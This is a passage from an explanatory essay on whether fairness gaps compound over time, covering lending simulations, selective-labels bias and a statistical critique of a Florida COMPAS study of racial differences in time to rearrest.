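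Whether a gap grows can also depend on whether we measure it in absolute numbers or in shares. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes the Pólya urn, a standard model of how the rich get richer. In each round, someone draws a ball at random from an urn and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the urn starts with six red balls and four blue ones, red's expected lead grows from 2 balls to 20 after ninety draws, but its expected share stays at 60% throughout.

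So far the decisions have stayed fair in every period, but a fixed rule can satisfy the criterion at first and fail it later. Suppose a bank lends in proportion to standing. In the first period this is counterfactually fair, because standing does not yet depend on the group. From the second period on it does, so the same rule gives the two versions of a person different loans. These loans also widen the gap. If each unit of standing brings an extra 0.15 units through the loan, ρ rises from 0.9 to 1.05, and a gap that would have levelled off at 10 grows without limit. To stay fair, the bank would have to remove the group's accumulated effect from the score before each decision.

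### What sets ρ and c

The recurrence treats D as a fixed addition, but a decision can also change how much of the old gap survives. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tier Balancing*, study repeated credit decisions in which each applicant has a hidden "tier" H, the probability that they would repay. Each round multiplies it:

$$H_{t+1} = \min\{1,\ H_t\,[1 + \alpha_D(2D_t - 1) + \alpha_Y(2Y_t - 1)]\}$$

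D is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and Y is 1 if the applicant repays or would have repaid. The two α's set how strongly D and Y matter. With both α's at 0.1, we can start two versions of a person 0.2 apart and give them the same decision.

| Starting tiers | Expected gap if both approved | Expected gap if both refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.224 | 0.184 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.256 | 0.216 |
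| 1.0 and 0.8 | 0.072 | 0.232 |

This model has no c, so dividing each result by 0.2 gives ρ, which runs from 0.36 to 1.28. Approving both versions widens the gap in the middle of the scale, because approval multiplies each version's position and the better-placed one therefore gains more. At the top, approval nearly closes the gap, because the better-placed version can rise no further. Tang and colleagues are unusual in analysing counterfactually fair decisions in a model of this kind. Such decisions can bring the groups closer under certain conditions, but they are not guaranteed to. Tang and colleagues also prove that, in general, no single round of decisions can make the tier independent of the protected attribute.

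A refusal can itself harm the applicant. Liu and colleagues assumed that it doesn't, but Valdrighi and colleagues lower the applicant's score by 50 points for each refusal in most of their simulations in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*. They also give a medical example, in which an untreated patient deteriorates. With the same score changes as before for repayment and default, a loan is better for the applicant's score on average than a refusal if the chance of repayment exceeds 44%, instead of two thirds.

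If both versions of a person are refused and both lose 50 points, the gap between their scores stays the same. But if a lender's cutoff excludes 60% of one group and 30% of the other, the same penalty adds 15 points to the difference in average scores every round. And if only one version of a person has savings to fall back on, refusing both can hurt the other more.

People far below a cutoff may decide that reaching it isn't worth the effort, so the share ρ can depend on the size of the gap. Suppose ρ is 0.8 while the gap is below 3, and 1.1 once the gap is larger and people have stopped investing in skills. With c = 0.5, the gap settles at 2.5. If one bad year adds an extra unit, the gap rises to 3.5 and then grows without limit, even though nothing about the decisions has changed. By contrast, Liu and colleagues cite a labour-market model by Lily Hu and Yiling Chen (2018) in which requiring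 equal hiring rates in a temporary job market leads to lasting equality in the permanent one.

Dankloff et al. observe in *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* that most of this research tracks little besides applicants' qualifications. Their own simulation adds social influence between people. In *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, Zhang and Hosoi (2024) model mortgage lending and find conditions under which every choice of cutoff perpetuates existing disparities.

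### When only accepted people leave a record

A bank learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them. Because of this problem, known as selective labels, the bank can miss a gap between groups that it could act on.

| | Accepted | Of these, repay | Refused | Of these, would have repaid | Would repay in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50 | 45 (90%) | 50 | 35 (70%) | 80% |
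| Group 2 | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 40 (50%) | 58% |

In the bank's records, both groups repay at the same rate, but the true difference is 22 percentage points. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that a zero gap among accepted people does not imply a zero gap in the population. The problem is worst for equality of opportunity, which requires that creditworthy people in each group have the same chance of a loan. Everyone who is accepted gets a loan, so among accepted people that chance is always 100%, and the bank's own data can never show a violation. In the example, the true chances are 56% in one group and 31% in the other.

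The obvious remedy is to predict what refused applicants would have done. Write r for the share of a group that the bank refuses, and ε for the average amount by which the model overestimates repayment among those people. The gap on paper is then

$$\text{observed gap} = \text{true gap} + (r_1\varepsilon_1 - r_2\varepsilon_2)$$

If the model is right about group 1 but predicts that 62 of the 80 refused people in group 2 would have repaid, when the true number is 40, group 2 also appears to be at 80% and the observed gap disappears. An algorithm rewarded for a small observed gap can exploit such errors. The May 2026 paper's remedy is to keep the observed gap and the estimated bound on the prediction error each below half of the permitted gap, while accepting some uncertain applicants so that the model has data on people like them.

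In simulated lending, three existing methods that measured fairness only among accepted people left gaps of 0.30 to 0.41 in the approval rates of creditworthy applicants. A method that ignored fairness left a gap of 0.38. The new algorithm reduced the gap to 0.03 but made roughly 60% less profit than the method that ignored fairness. Starting from 1,000 units of money, the new algorithm ended with about 1,246, while the method that ignored fairness ended with 1,625.

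The guarantee assumes that everyone the bank might now refuse had some chance of acceptance earlier. A bank with a fixed cutoff breaks this assumption. A variant that always refused the least promising applicants still kept the lending gap to 0.05. This is encouraging, but the simulated applicants differed only in their group and a score from 1 to 10.

The danger is that ρ in the recurrence stays high by default. If a bank refuses a group, it gets no records from that group that could overturn the refusal, and a bank that sees no gap has little reason to look for one.

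### Lending simulations since 2018

Much of the work on these dynamics uses models of lending and mostly tests group criteria instead of counterfactual fairness. Liu and colleagues proved that imposing demographic parity or equality of opportunity for a single round can raise a disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. In their simulations with American credit scores, described earlier, equality of opportunity did not lower the group's average at either of the cost ratios they tried. They also showed that a bank that underestimates a group's scores lends that group too little, which makes criteria that increase lending more likely to help.

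Liu and colleagues deliberately stopped after one round. They note that the mathematics allows more rounds, but that over longer periods the wider economy might matter more than the lender's choices. In the recurrence, c would then far outweigh the lender's effect.

*Fairness Is Not Static* (D'Amour et al., 2020) simulates repeated decisions with software released by Google. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes the lending results. Over 100 steps, one simulated bank maximised profit and another did so subject to equality of opportunity. The constrained bank sometimes used a lower cutoff for the group with worse credit. More of that group's members then defaulted, and the credit gap ended up wider than under the profit-maximising bank. The group also received many more loans, so whether it was better off depends on whether one counts loans or credit scores.

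A second finding from the simulations is that equal rates between groups at every step did not produce equal rates over the whole run. Suppose a bank approves 80% of creditworthy applicants in both groups in the first year and 40% in the second. If group 1 has 100 such applicants in the first year and 20 in the second, and group 2 has the reverse, the bank approves 88 of 120 (73%) in group 1 and 56 of 120 (47%) in group 2, even though its approval rates were equal in each year.

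In the November 2026 paper, Valdrighi and colleagues ask how much weight a lender should give to fairness once its decisions have changed the applicants. The weight runs from 0 (only the lender's loss counts) to 1 (only fairness counts). Fairness here means a lower refusal rate for whichever group is refused more often. They drew 500,000 simulated applicants from the 2003 credit data, applied one round of lending and score changes, and applied the same cutoffs again.

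| Points gained by repaying | Smallest weight worth choosing | Cutoff for Black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 |

With a weight of 0, the cutoff for Black applicants was about 655. Any weight below the one in the table was a poor choice, because some larger weight could make the lender or the worse-off group better off without making the other worse off. The cutoff for white applicants did not change.

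The reason lies with applicants at the lender's break-even point. The lender expects no profit from them today, but accepting them shows which ones repay. Those who do become profitable customers, and the lender can refuse the others next time at no cost.

The result depends on which definition of fairness the lender uses. When the lender instead tried to equalise the two refusal rates, it also raised the cutoff for white applicants, from about 600 to 700 at a fairness weight near 0.4. White applicants made up 88% of the sample, and the lender's later loss was lowest with no weight on fairness. In another run, repaying added no points to an applicant's score and defaulting subtracted 150. Putting more weight on fairness then made Black applicants less qualified, while the lender appeared to improve when judged by its accuracy.

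Valdrighi and colleagues study one round of feedback and leave repetition to later work. Their results show that fairer lending can pay for itself after that round, but not whether the gap between the groups then compounds, because ρ and c cannot be separated using a single round.

### Gaps that shrink by themselves

Under the recurrence, gaps can also shrink without any intervention. If c falls to zero and ρ is 0.9, any gap halves in about seven periods. A gap that starts above its long-run level shrinks even if new disadvantage keeps arriving. With ρ = 0.5 and c = 1, a gap of 6 falls to 4, then 3, then 2.5, approaching 2. Someone who saw only those periods might credit the decline to whatever policy was in force. Ceilings and diminishing returns to effort also narrow gaps, and the bottom row of the tier example shows the effect of a ceiling.

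The May 2026 paper includes a simulation of school admission based on Brazil's national exam. Students become more likely to pass if a preparatory programme selects them or if they pass the current exam, and less likely as they age. The disadvantaged group's chance of passing rose under all the algorithms, including one that only maximised its reward, but this does not necessarily mean that the gap between the groups narrowed. The average difference between the groups over the run was between 0.12 and 0.18, and no algorithm met the target of 0.05.

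Whether a simulated gap grows, levels off or fades depends largely on which changes the modeller allows. In the November 2026 lending model, a refusal can never raise a score, so under an unchanged cutoff a refused applicant stays refused forever. The May 2026 paper also simulates bail decisions, but the only change it allows is that a person who reoffends on bail gains one prior offence. Records therefore never get shorter, and detention has no effect on later life. Because neither model lets people recover from a refusal or a longer record, we can't use them to estimate how often real gaps fade.

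Checking for compounding takes at least three measurements of the gap, or two if we know that it started at zero. In the recurrence, each increase is ρ times the one before, so dividing an increase by the previous one gives an estimate of ρ. Early estimates are imprecise. If the gap starts at zero and each later measurement has a standard error of 0.1, the estimate of ρ after two periods has a standard error of about 0.2, which is too large to distinguish 0.9 from 1.05.

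More data would reduce that error but wouldn't show why the gap grows faster each period. Increases of 1, 1.05 and 1.1025 fit a constant c with ρ = 1.05 just as well as a ρ of exactly 1 in surroundings that get 5% worse every period. To tell these apart, a researcher has to compare people who face the same surroundings but start with gaps of different sizes, and see whether the larger gaps grow faster.

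## What did the Florida study of time to rearrest find?

The growing gaps described so far came from equations and simulations. In *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025) looked for one in real arrest records by comparing how long Black and white defendants in the same risk category went without a new arrest. In the low-risk category, Black defendants were rearrested sooner than white defendants, and the difference became statistically detectable about nine months after release. The claim that fairness can hold at first and fail later comes from the paper's first version, dated April 2025.

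### COMPAS and the 2016 dispute

The risk categories came from COMPAS, the commercial score that ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), most people booked into jail in Broward County, Florida, answer a questionnaire, and the software computes scores from 1 to 10. Scores up to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The county uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica compared the scores with arrests over the next two years. Among defendants who were not rearrested, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who were rearrested, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score.

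Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, traced the conflict between these error rates and Northpointe's defence to an identity that holds for any score with a cutoff:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

Here p is the share of a group with a new arrest, and PPV is the same share among those with a medium or high score. Northpointe had found PPV to be about equal for both races. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates that ProPublica compared. In ProPublica's data, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. If PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 for both races, FPR is 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white ones.

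These statistics record only whether someone was rearrested within two years, and ProPublica applied that cutoff incorrectly. It left out people scored after 1 April 2014 who had no new arrest, because their two years were not yet up. But Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that it kept 998 people scored after that date who had been rearrested. Removing them lowers the two-year rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2% but barely changes the racial difference in error rates. In the corrected data, about 27% of low-risk Black defendants and 22% of low-risk white defendants were rearrested within two years. An analysis of the time to rearrest doesn't need this cutoff, because it counts each person for as long as they were followed.

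### The causal graph

Han and colleagues' causal graph includes a defendant's race, A, and score group, M, which is low, medium or high. M also stands in for the decisions that courts base on the score. τ is the time from release to rearrest, and τ′ is the time from release until observation ends for some other reason. Observation may end because the person returns to custody without a new crime, for instance after missing a probation meeting, or because the study ends. The records show only the shorter of the two times. If that is τ′, the case is censored, meaning we know that the person had no new arrest up to that point but not what would have happened later.

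The remaining variable, U, is the context: social and economic conditions that the researchers do not observe. Context may affect the score group and both times, and the score group may also affect both times. A dashed two-headed arrow shows that context and race are associated, without specifying the cause.

The graph has no arrow from race to either time, because Han and colleagues assume that race does not directly affect when a rearrest happens among people with the same context and score group. Any racial difference within a score group must then involve context. For example, an officer who is quicker to arrest Black suspects fits the graph only if we count his behaviour as context.

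The system satisfies *interventional racial parity* if, for every score group m and every time t,

$$P(\tau > t \mid do(A = \text{white}), M = m) = P(\tau > t \mid do(A = \text{Black}), M = m)$$

This means that within each score group, the same share of people would not yet have been rearrested at every point in time, whatever race others perceived them to be. The revised paper intervenes on perceived race because of the doubts about treating race itself as a cause.

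Like lookahead counterfactual fairness, this criterion concerns what happens after the decision. But it compares distributions for a whole score group, so it has the same weakness shown in the coin-toss example.

### From the graph to a test

Nobody can set a defendant's perceived race and watch what follows. Han and colleagues therefore test a hypothesis that has observable consequences: that context has no direct effect on either time. This is their null hypothesis. If it is true, we can delete the arrows from context to τ and τ′, and every remaining route from race to rearrest passes through the score group. Among people in the same score group, race then carries no information about the time to rearrest:

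$$P(\tau > t \mid do(A = a), M = m) = P(\tau > t \mid A = a, M = m) = P(\tau > t \mid M = m)$$

The first expression involves an intervention, but anyone with arrest records can estimate the second. If the null hypothesis holds, the two races have the same curve within each score group, so if the curves differ, the hypothesis is false and something beyond the score group affects the outcome. The theorem proves only that the null hypothesis implies parity, so rejecting the hypothesis does not by itself prove that parity fails.

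The curves are survival curves, which show the share of people still without a new arrest at each time. *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* explains that when some cases are censored, the usual method is to multiply together the shares of people who get through each successive period without a new arrest. Suppose 100 people leave jail and 10 have a new arrest in the first month. Another 10 then return to custody for missed appointments, and 4 of the remaining 80 have a new arrest in the second month. The estimated share without a new arrest after two months is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. The 10 who returned to custody count in the first month and drop out of the calculation afterwards.

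To compare two such curves, Han and colleagues use the log-rank test, a standard method from medical trials. On each day with a rearrest, the test compares the number of rearrests in one group with the number expected if both groups faced the same risk. Say 1,000 white and 900 Black defendants are still under observation without a new arrest, and three rearrests occur that day. The expected number among Black defendants is 3 × 900/1,900, or 1.42. If two of the three are Black, the excess is 0.58. Adding up these differences until the follow-up horizon h, and dividing by the standard deviation of the sum, gives the log-rank statistic:

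$$Z(h) = \frac{\sum_{t \le h}(O_t - E_t)}{\sqrt{V(h)}}$$

O and E are the observed and expected rearrests among Black defendants on day t, and V(h) is the variance of the sum. *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, a classic guide to the method, recommends a single comparison covering all periods. Han and colleagues want to know when a difference appears, so they compute the statistic at every horizon.

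Testing for a difference at many horizons raises the risk of a false positive. If no difference exists, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding one, and ten independent tests have about a 40% chance of finding at least one. The risk grows more slowly here because successive horizons share most of their data.

The revised paper deals with this by shuffling the race labels within each score group. Under the null hypothesis, these labels are interchangeable, so any reassignment of them is as likely as the real one. For each shuffle, the researchers leave everyone's times unchanged, compute the statistic at every horizon and record its largest deviation from zero. The 95th percentile of these maximums over many shuffles becomes the threshold. Because the threshold is based on the largest deviation at any horizon, the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the follow-up is at most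 about 5%. The first horizon at which the real statistic crosses the threshold is the *detectability onset*.

According to *Accurate Computation of Survival Statistics in Genome-Wide Studies*, the version of the log-rank test that uses shuffling assumes that both groups have the same pattern of censoring. Han and colleagues include this assumption in their null hypothesis, which also rules out any effect of context on returns to custody. A rejection could therefore partly reflect racial differences in those returns.

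### What the arrest records showed

The study covers 8,690 defendants, who had 2,410 rearrests. ProPublica collected the scores for 2013 and 2014 and criminal records up to 1 April 2016. The records therefore extend 15 to 39 months past the day of scoring, so the follow-up comfortably covers the first nine months for almost everyone. Estimates at two years rely on the people scored earlier.

In the low-risk group, 409 of 2,362 white defendants (17.3%) and 492 of 2,179 Black defendants (22.6%) had a new arrest. The test rejected the null hypothesis for this group, with a p-value of 0.0005 after adjustment for repeated looks, and the detectability onset was day 270. The gap in cumulative rearrest, which allows for unequal follow-up, reached 6.5 percentage points.

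The hazard ratio was 1.25, with a confidence interval from 1.09 to 1.43. Among low-risk defendants who had so far avoided a new arrest, Black defendants were rearrested at a rate about 25% higher than white defendants. *Meta‐Analysis Using Time‐to‐Event Data* gives a formula for the hazard ratio in terms of observed and expected events. Working backwards from it, we would expect about 442 rearrests among the Black defendants if both races had faced the same risk, and the records contain 50 more than that.

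ProPublica had published evidence of the same gap in 2016. It fitted a model of time to rearrest to data on 8,716 Black and white defendants and defendants of other races, and let the effect of race vary by score group. The last column of the table shows the model's coefficients as hazard ratios.

| Score group | Adjusted p-value (Han and colleagues) | Detectability onset | Black–white hazard ratio (ProPublica's model) |
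|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.0005 | day 270 | 1.32 |
| Medium | 0.41 | none | 1.11 |
| High | 0.66 | none | 1.09 |

ProPublica starts the clock when a person receives the score and pauses it during jail terms, while Han and colleagues start it at release and stop it at any return to custody. Both analyses still find a clear gap among low-risk defendants. Han and colleagues also examine when the gap appears, guard against false alarms and interpret the gap causally.

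The p-values for the medium- and high-risk groups do not show that Black and white defendants fared equally there. The two groups had 1,509 rearrests between them. With about 750 in each, the logarithm of the hazard ratio has a standard error of at least about 0.07, and a test would usually fail to detect a true ratio of 1.1. In April 2025, Han and colleagues went too far when they took the lack of a significant difference as a sign that the scores "effectively capture recidivism patterns" in these groups.

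It is also uncertain whether the gap is larger among low-risk defendants than among the rest. ProPublica tested this directly, and the differences between the low-risk group and the other two narrowly missed significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.058 for medium and 0.057 for high). There is strong evidence of a gap among low-risk defendants but weaker evidence that it is larger than in the other groups, although the revised paper recommends paying particular attention to low-risk defendants.

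Han and colleagues also conclude from the onset that two studies of the same low-risk defendants can reach opposite conclusions if one follows them for six months and the other for two years. The choice of horizon can then determine which policy the evidence seems to support.

### Three checks on the result

The low-risk group combines scores from 1 to 4, which could by itself create a racial gap in rearrest rates. Suppose 10% of people with scores of 1 or 2 are rearrested and 30% of those with scores of 3 or 4, regardless of race. If 70% of the white defendants in the group but only 50% of the Black defendants have scores of 1 or 2, the overall rearrest rate is 16% for white defendants and 20% for Black defendants. This is a realistic concern because ProPublica found that white defendants' scores clustered at the low end while Black defendants' scores were spread evenly. Han and colleagues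 therefore compared people with identical scores, and the disparity persisted. In the April version's analysis of single scores, the difference was significant only at scores of 3 and 4. They suggested that too few people may have had the other scores.

For the second check, the researchers deliberately changed the risk scores in the direction that would weaken their finding. The disparity remained here too, so it does not depend on every defendant's score being exactly right.

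The third check drops the main analysis's assumption that people who return to custody for non-criminal reasons would otherwise have had the same risk of rearrest as those who stayed free. That assumption may well be false, since someone who misses probation meetings may also be more likely to commit a new crime. The check uses a competing-risks analysis, which treats rearrest and return to custody as separate outcomes and counts whichever comes first. It estimates the share of defendants who are rearrested before any such return. The racial difference remained in this analysis too.

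### What the records leave out

The data include demographic details, criminal histories, COMPAS scores and later arrests, but not housing, employment or social support. In the April version, the authors acknowledge that they could not check whether socioeconomic conditions caused the disparity. The test can show that the score group doesn't account for all of the disparity, but it can't identify the other factors involved.

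The score may already reflect some of these conditions. Northpointe told ProPublica in 2016 that its formula includes education and whether a defendant has a job, so differences in employment at the time of arrest may have influenced who ended up in the low-risk group. Losing a job or a home after release could not have affected who was in that group.

The missing factor could also be a more ordinary flaw in the score. Among defendants with a high score, ProPublica found that 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men were rearrested within two years, so the same score meant a lower risk for women. If this was also true of low scores, and if a larger share of the low-risk white defendants were women, white defendants would have had fewer rearrests even with identical housing and jobs. A better formula could remove such a gap, whereas Han and colleagues argue for policies that go beyond improving the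 algorithm.

Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of reoffending. ProPublica counted new offences that led to a jail booking, and left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. Whether an offence leads to an arrest depends partly on the police, and the April version lists differences in law enforcement among the limits of the data. ProPublica took the criminal records from the county clerk's website, so it would have missed many arrests in other places. It matched the records to scores by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a sample of 400 cases. Random errors would mostly obscure a racial difference, but missing arrests could create one in the data if white defendants left the county more often.

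### How the claim changed between versions

In April 2025, Han and colleagues called their criterion "counterfactual racial parity" and described it as a test of counterfactual fairness. Their formula already compared whole score groups under an intervention on race, as it does now, so the revision corrects the name to "interventional racial parity". The revision also describes the 2017 definition by Kusner and colleagues as a constraint on a predictor, which distinguishes it from a criterion about rearrest.

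The term "counterfactual racial disparity" still appears in the abstract of *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* for a workshop at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. The revision that renamed it therefore probably dates from late 2025 at the earliest.

The difference first became significant at about seven months in the April version and at about nine in the revision. In April, Han and colleagues ran a separate log-rank test at each horizon and called a difference significant whenever the p-value fell below 0.05. The revision's shuffling procedure sets a higher threshold, which a growing statistic takes longer to reach, and this is probably why the onset moved. The difference between the defendants in month eight was the same under both methods. Han and colleagues found the same pattern with the COMPAS score for violent reoffending, again only in the low-risk group.

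The authors' conclusions changed the most. In the April version's discussion, they wrote that counterfactual fairness "may hold in the short term but falters over longer periods", and attributed this to cumulative and compounding inequalities in society. In its closing section, they more cautiously called compounding one possible explanation. The workshop abstract suggested that structural disparities "may accumulate and exacerbate recidivism risks over time". The revised abstract says only that factors beyond the score, possibly including disparities in housing, employment and social support, may shape recidivism over time. It also reports that the test "detects no racial disparity" at short horizons, which leaves open whether parity held then.

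## Does a gap detected at nine months mean that fairness held until then?

No, the significant result on day 270 is evidence of a gap during the first 270 days, because the test uses only rearrests from that period. If the two races had been equally likely to have a new arrest on every day until then, the statistic could have crossed the threshold only by chance. The result does not establish when in those nine months the gap began or whether it grew.

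In April 2025, Han and colleagues found no significant difference in the first seven months and took this as a sign of "limited or no influence of additional contextual factors" in that period. In the revised paper, they concede that analyses with a short follow-up lack power. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* calls the April reading a common and fundamental mistake, because a real difference can fail to reach significance when the data are few or noisy. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that a conventional p-value can be evidence against the hypothesis of no difference but never for it.

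### How many rearrests the test needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a gap of a given size, if that gap exists. In a comparison of survival curves, power depends on the number of events much more than on the number of people. A formula by the statistician David Schoenfeld, which *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* uses to plan a clinical trial, gives the number of events required:

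$$D = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{\text{power}})^2}{p(1-p)\,(\ln \text{HR})^2}$$

HR is the hazard ratio, assumed constant, and p is the proportion of people in one group. The z terms are points on the normal curve, 1.96 for a test at the 5% level and 0.84 for 80% power.

Black defendants made up 48% of the low-risk group. To detect a hazard ratio of 1.25 with 80% power at the 5% level, the test needs about 630 rearrests. The revised paper's stricter threshold, equivalent to a p-value of 0.0047 at any single horizon, raises the first z term to 2.83 and the requirement to about 1,080 rearrests. The low-risk group had 901 rearrests in the whole study.

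The ratio of 1.25 is adjusted, and the raw counts suggest a larger gap. If we followed both races for equally long and found new arrests among 17.3% of one and 22.6% of the other, the hazard ratio would be ln(0.774)/ln(0.827), or about 1.35. The log-rank test compares the raw curves, so 1.35 is better than 1.25 for estimating when the test should detect a gap. At that ratio, it needs about 350 rearrests at the 5% level and 600 at the stricter one.

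### When a constant gap would surface

To convert rearrests into months, I assume that low-risk defendants were rearrested at a constant rate, fitted to the 901 cases and to records covering 15 to 39 months. The next table shows the chance that a single test at each horizon would cross the stricter threshold if the hazard ratio were constant from the day of release.

| Follow-up | Rearrests so far | Chance of detection, ratio 1.25 | Chance of detection, ratio 1.35 |
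|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 110 | 5% | 10% |
| 6 months | 220 | 12% | 27% |
| 9 months | 325 | 21% | 45% |
| 12 months | 430 | 30% | 61% |
| Whole study | 901 | 70% | 95% |

So a study of this size would usually miss a constant gap at six months, even the larger one. On average, a ratio of 1.35 brings the statistic to the threshold after about 355 rearrests, which is in month ten, and the actual onset was in month nine. The April version used the ordinary 5% threshold at each horizon. With a constant ratio between 1.25 and 1.35, the statistic would typically cross that threshold between months five and nine, and it actually crossed at about month seven.

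Suppose instead that the gap opened late, with the two races having identical rearrest rates for six months and the ratio then jumping to 1.49. This would give about the same overall difference by the end of the study, but the early months would add rearrests without adding any excess, which would dilute the signal. The statistic would typically reach the threshold in about month sixteen. It would have a 5% chance of being over the threshold at month nine, compared with 45% for the constant gap.

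This calculation is rough, and every onset in it would come earlier if rearrests cluster soon after release. We also can't conclude from it that the gap existed on the first day, since a gap that opened a month or two after release would fit almost as well. But the timing that looked like evidence of six or seven fair months is about what we would expect from a constant gap.

### Curves that drift apart at a constant ratio

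According to the April discussion, disparities also "become more pronounced over extended follow-up periods". The distance between the curves does grow, but it grows even when the hazard ratio is constant. With a constant ratio of 1.35, the shares with a new arrest change as follows:

| White defendants | Black defendants | Gap in percentage points | Black share divided by white share |
|---|---|---|---|
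| 5% | 6.7% | 1.7 | 1.34 |
| 10% | 13.3% | 3.3 | 1.33 |
| 20% | 26.0% | 6.0 | 1.30 |
| 40% | 49.8% | 9.8 | 1.25 |
| 60% | 71.0% | 11.0 | 1.18 |
| 80% | 88.6% | 8.6 | 1.11 |
| 90% | 95.5% | 5.5 | 1.06 |

The low-risk defendants in Florida stayed within the first few rows, where the absolute gap rises almost in proportion to the share rearrested. In a group where nearly everyone is eventually rearrested, as can happen when researchers follow released prisoners for many years, the same hazard ratio produces an absolute gap that widens and then closes. The relative gap shrinks from the first row to the last. One unchanging hazard ratio could therefore produce both a headline that racial differences in rearrest "narrow over ten years" and another that they "widen over two". Anyone comparing cohorts needs the absolute and relative gaps for each year, and the share of each group rearrested by then.

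### What would show that the gap grew

The most direct evidence would be a hazard ratio that rises with time. Researchers can estimate it separately for early and late periods, or let it change smoothly by adding an interaction between race and time to the model:

$$\ln \text{HR}(t) = \beta + \gamma t$$

A positive γ means that the hazard ratio rises over time. *Variables with time-varying effects and the Cox model* estimates how such ratios change in breast cancer. For grade II tumours compared with grade I, the fitted log hazard ratio is 1.71 − 0.14t, with t in years, so the hazard ratio falls from 4.8 after one year to 2.7 after five. For hormone receptor status, it falls from 1.8 to 1.0. The ordinary Cox model, which assumes a constant ratio, had found no significant effect of hormone receptor status.

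The Florida data are only just large enough for such a test. In the earlier example of a late-opening gap, the ratio is 1 for six months and 1.49 afterwards. There would be about 220 rearrests in the first period and 680 in the second, and the difference between the two ratios would be significant at the 5% level about seven times in ten. A smaller rise, say from 1.25 to 1.40, would almost always go undetected.

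Showing that parity held early on calls for an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter. The null hypothesis is then that the true gap is at least that large, rather than zero as in a usual test. *Survival analysis under non-proportional hazards* (2020) describes versions for comparing two survival curves at one point in time or over an interval. In the simplest version, the researcher can declare equivalence if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies inside the margin. For a test at the 5% level, this is usually the 90% interval.

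At six months, with about 5% of low-risk defendants rearrested, that interval would extend about one percentage point either side of the estimate. With a margin of two points, the study would pass the test about 86% of the time if the races truly had equal rates. But a constant ratio of 1.35 implies a gap of only 1.4 points at six months, so the gap we are trying to exclude would fall within that margin. A one-point margin would exclude it, but the study would then need about 15,800 low-risk defendants for 80% power, and it had 4,541.

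The claim that fairness held and then failed requires both early parity and a gap that grew later. Neither version of the study tests for either, since neither reports an equivalence test, a hazard ratio that varies with time or a test of interaction between race and time.

### Those most at risk leave first

Even if someone ran the interaction test and found that the hazard ratio changed over time, this would not mean that anyone's circumstances had changed. A hazard ratio compares people who have not yet had the event, and that group changes every month because those most at risk leave it soonest.

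Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *How to interpret hazard ratios*, give an example with a drug that halves everyone's risk of death. Half of the patients carry an undiscovered gene that multiplies their risk by five:

| | Hazard without the drug | Hazard with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| With the gene | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Without the gene | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The ratio is 0.5 in each row and never changes. But nobody can see the gene, so a trial can only estimate the ratio for everyone together. This overall ratio also starts at 0.5. Carriers die faster without the drug than with it, so fewer of them remain among the untreated survivors, and that group looks healthier as a result. By time 7 the overall ratio has risen to 0.73, as if the drug were wearing off. It later falls as the carriers die out in both groups, reaching 0.54 by time 20.

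The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán raised this problem in a widely cited 2010 commentary, *The Hazards of Hazard Ratios*. In his example, a trial of hormone therapy, the hazard ratio fell from 1.81 in the first year to about 0.70 after six years. A harmful treatment could seem protective merely because it had already harmed the most susceptible patients. Hernán and Mats Stensrud later argued that researchers should stop testing for constant hazard ratios, which would eliminate the interaction test too.

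Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, found that it takes a very strong hidden factor to produce a pattern like the hormone trial's. In one of their simulations, a quarter of the participants carried a hidden factor that multiplied their risk by ten, and about a fifth of all participants had the event, close to the share in Florida's low-risk group. The logarithm of the hazard ratio came out 6% too low in the second year and 33% too low in the tenth. They also argue that many changes in hazard ratios are real. In the first weeks after a kidney transplant, for instance, patients die at 2.8 times the rate of those still waiting for one. After a year, the ratio is 0.3.

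In these examples, randomisation or simulation gives both groups the same mix of hidden risks at the start, and a harmful effect then appears to fade. If the groups in Florida also started with the same mix, a constant racial gap would appear to shrink, so a rising ratio would be good evidence that the gap was growing.

But nobody assigned race at random, and low-risk Black and white defendants may have started with different mixes of individual risk. Suppose that 10% of the white defendants have a 5% monthly hazard of rearrest and the other 90% have a hazard of 0.5%, which averages 0.95%. Suppose also that every Black defendant has a hazard of 0.95%, and that no individual's hazard changes over time.

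| | At release | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants with a new arrest | 0% | 9.8% | 17.2% |
| Black defendants with a new arrest | 0% | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Current hazard ratio | 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.43 |

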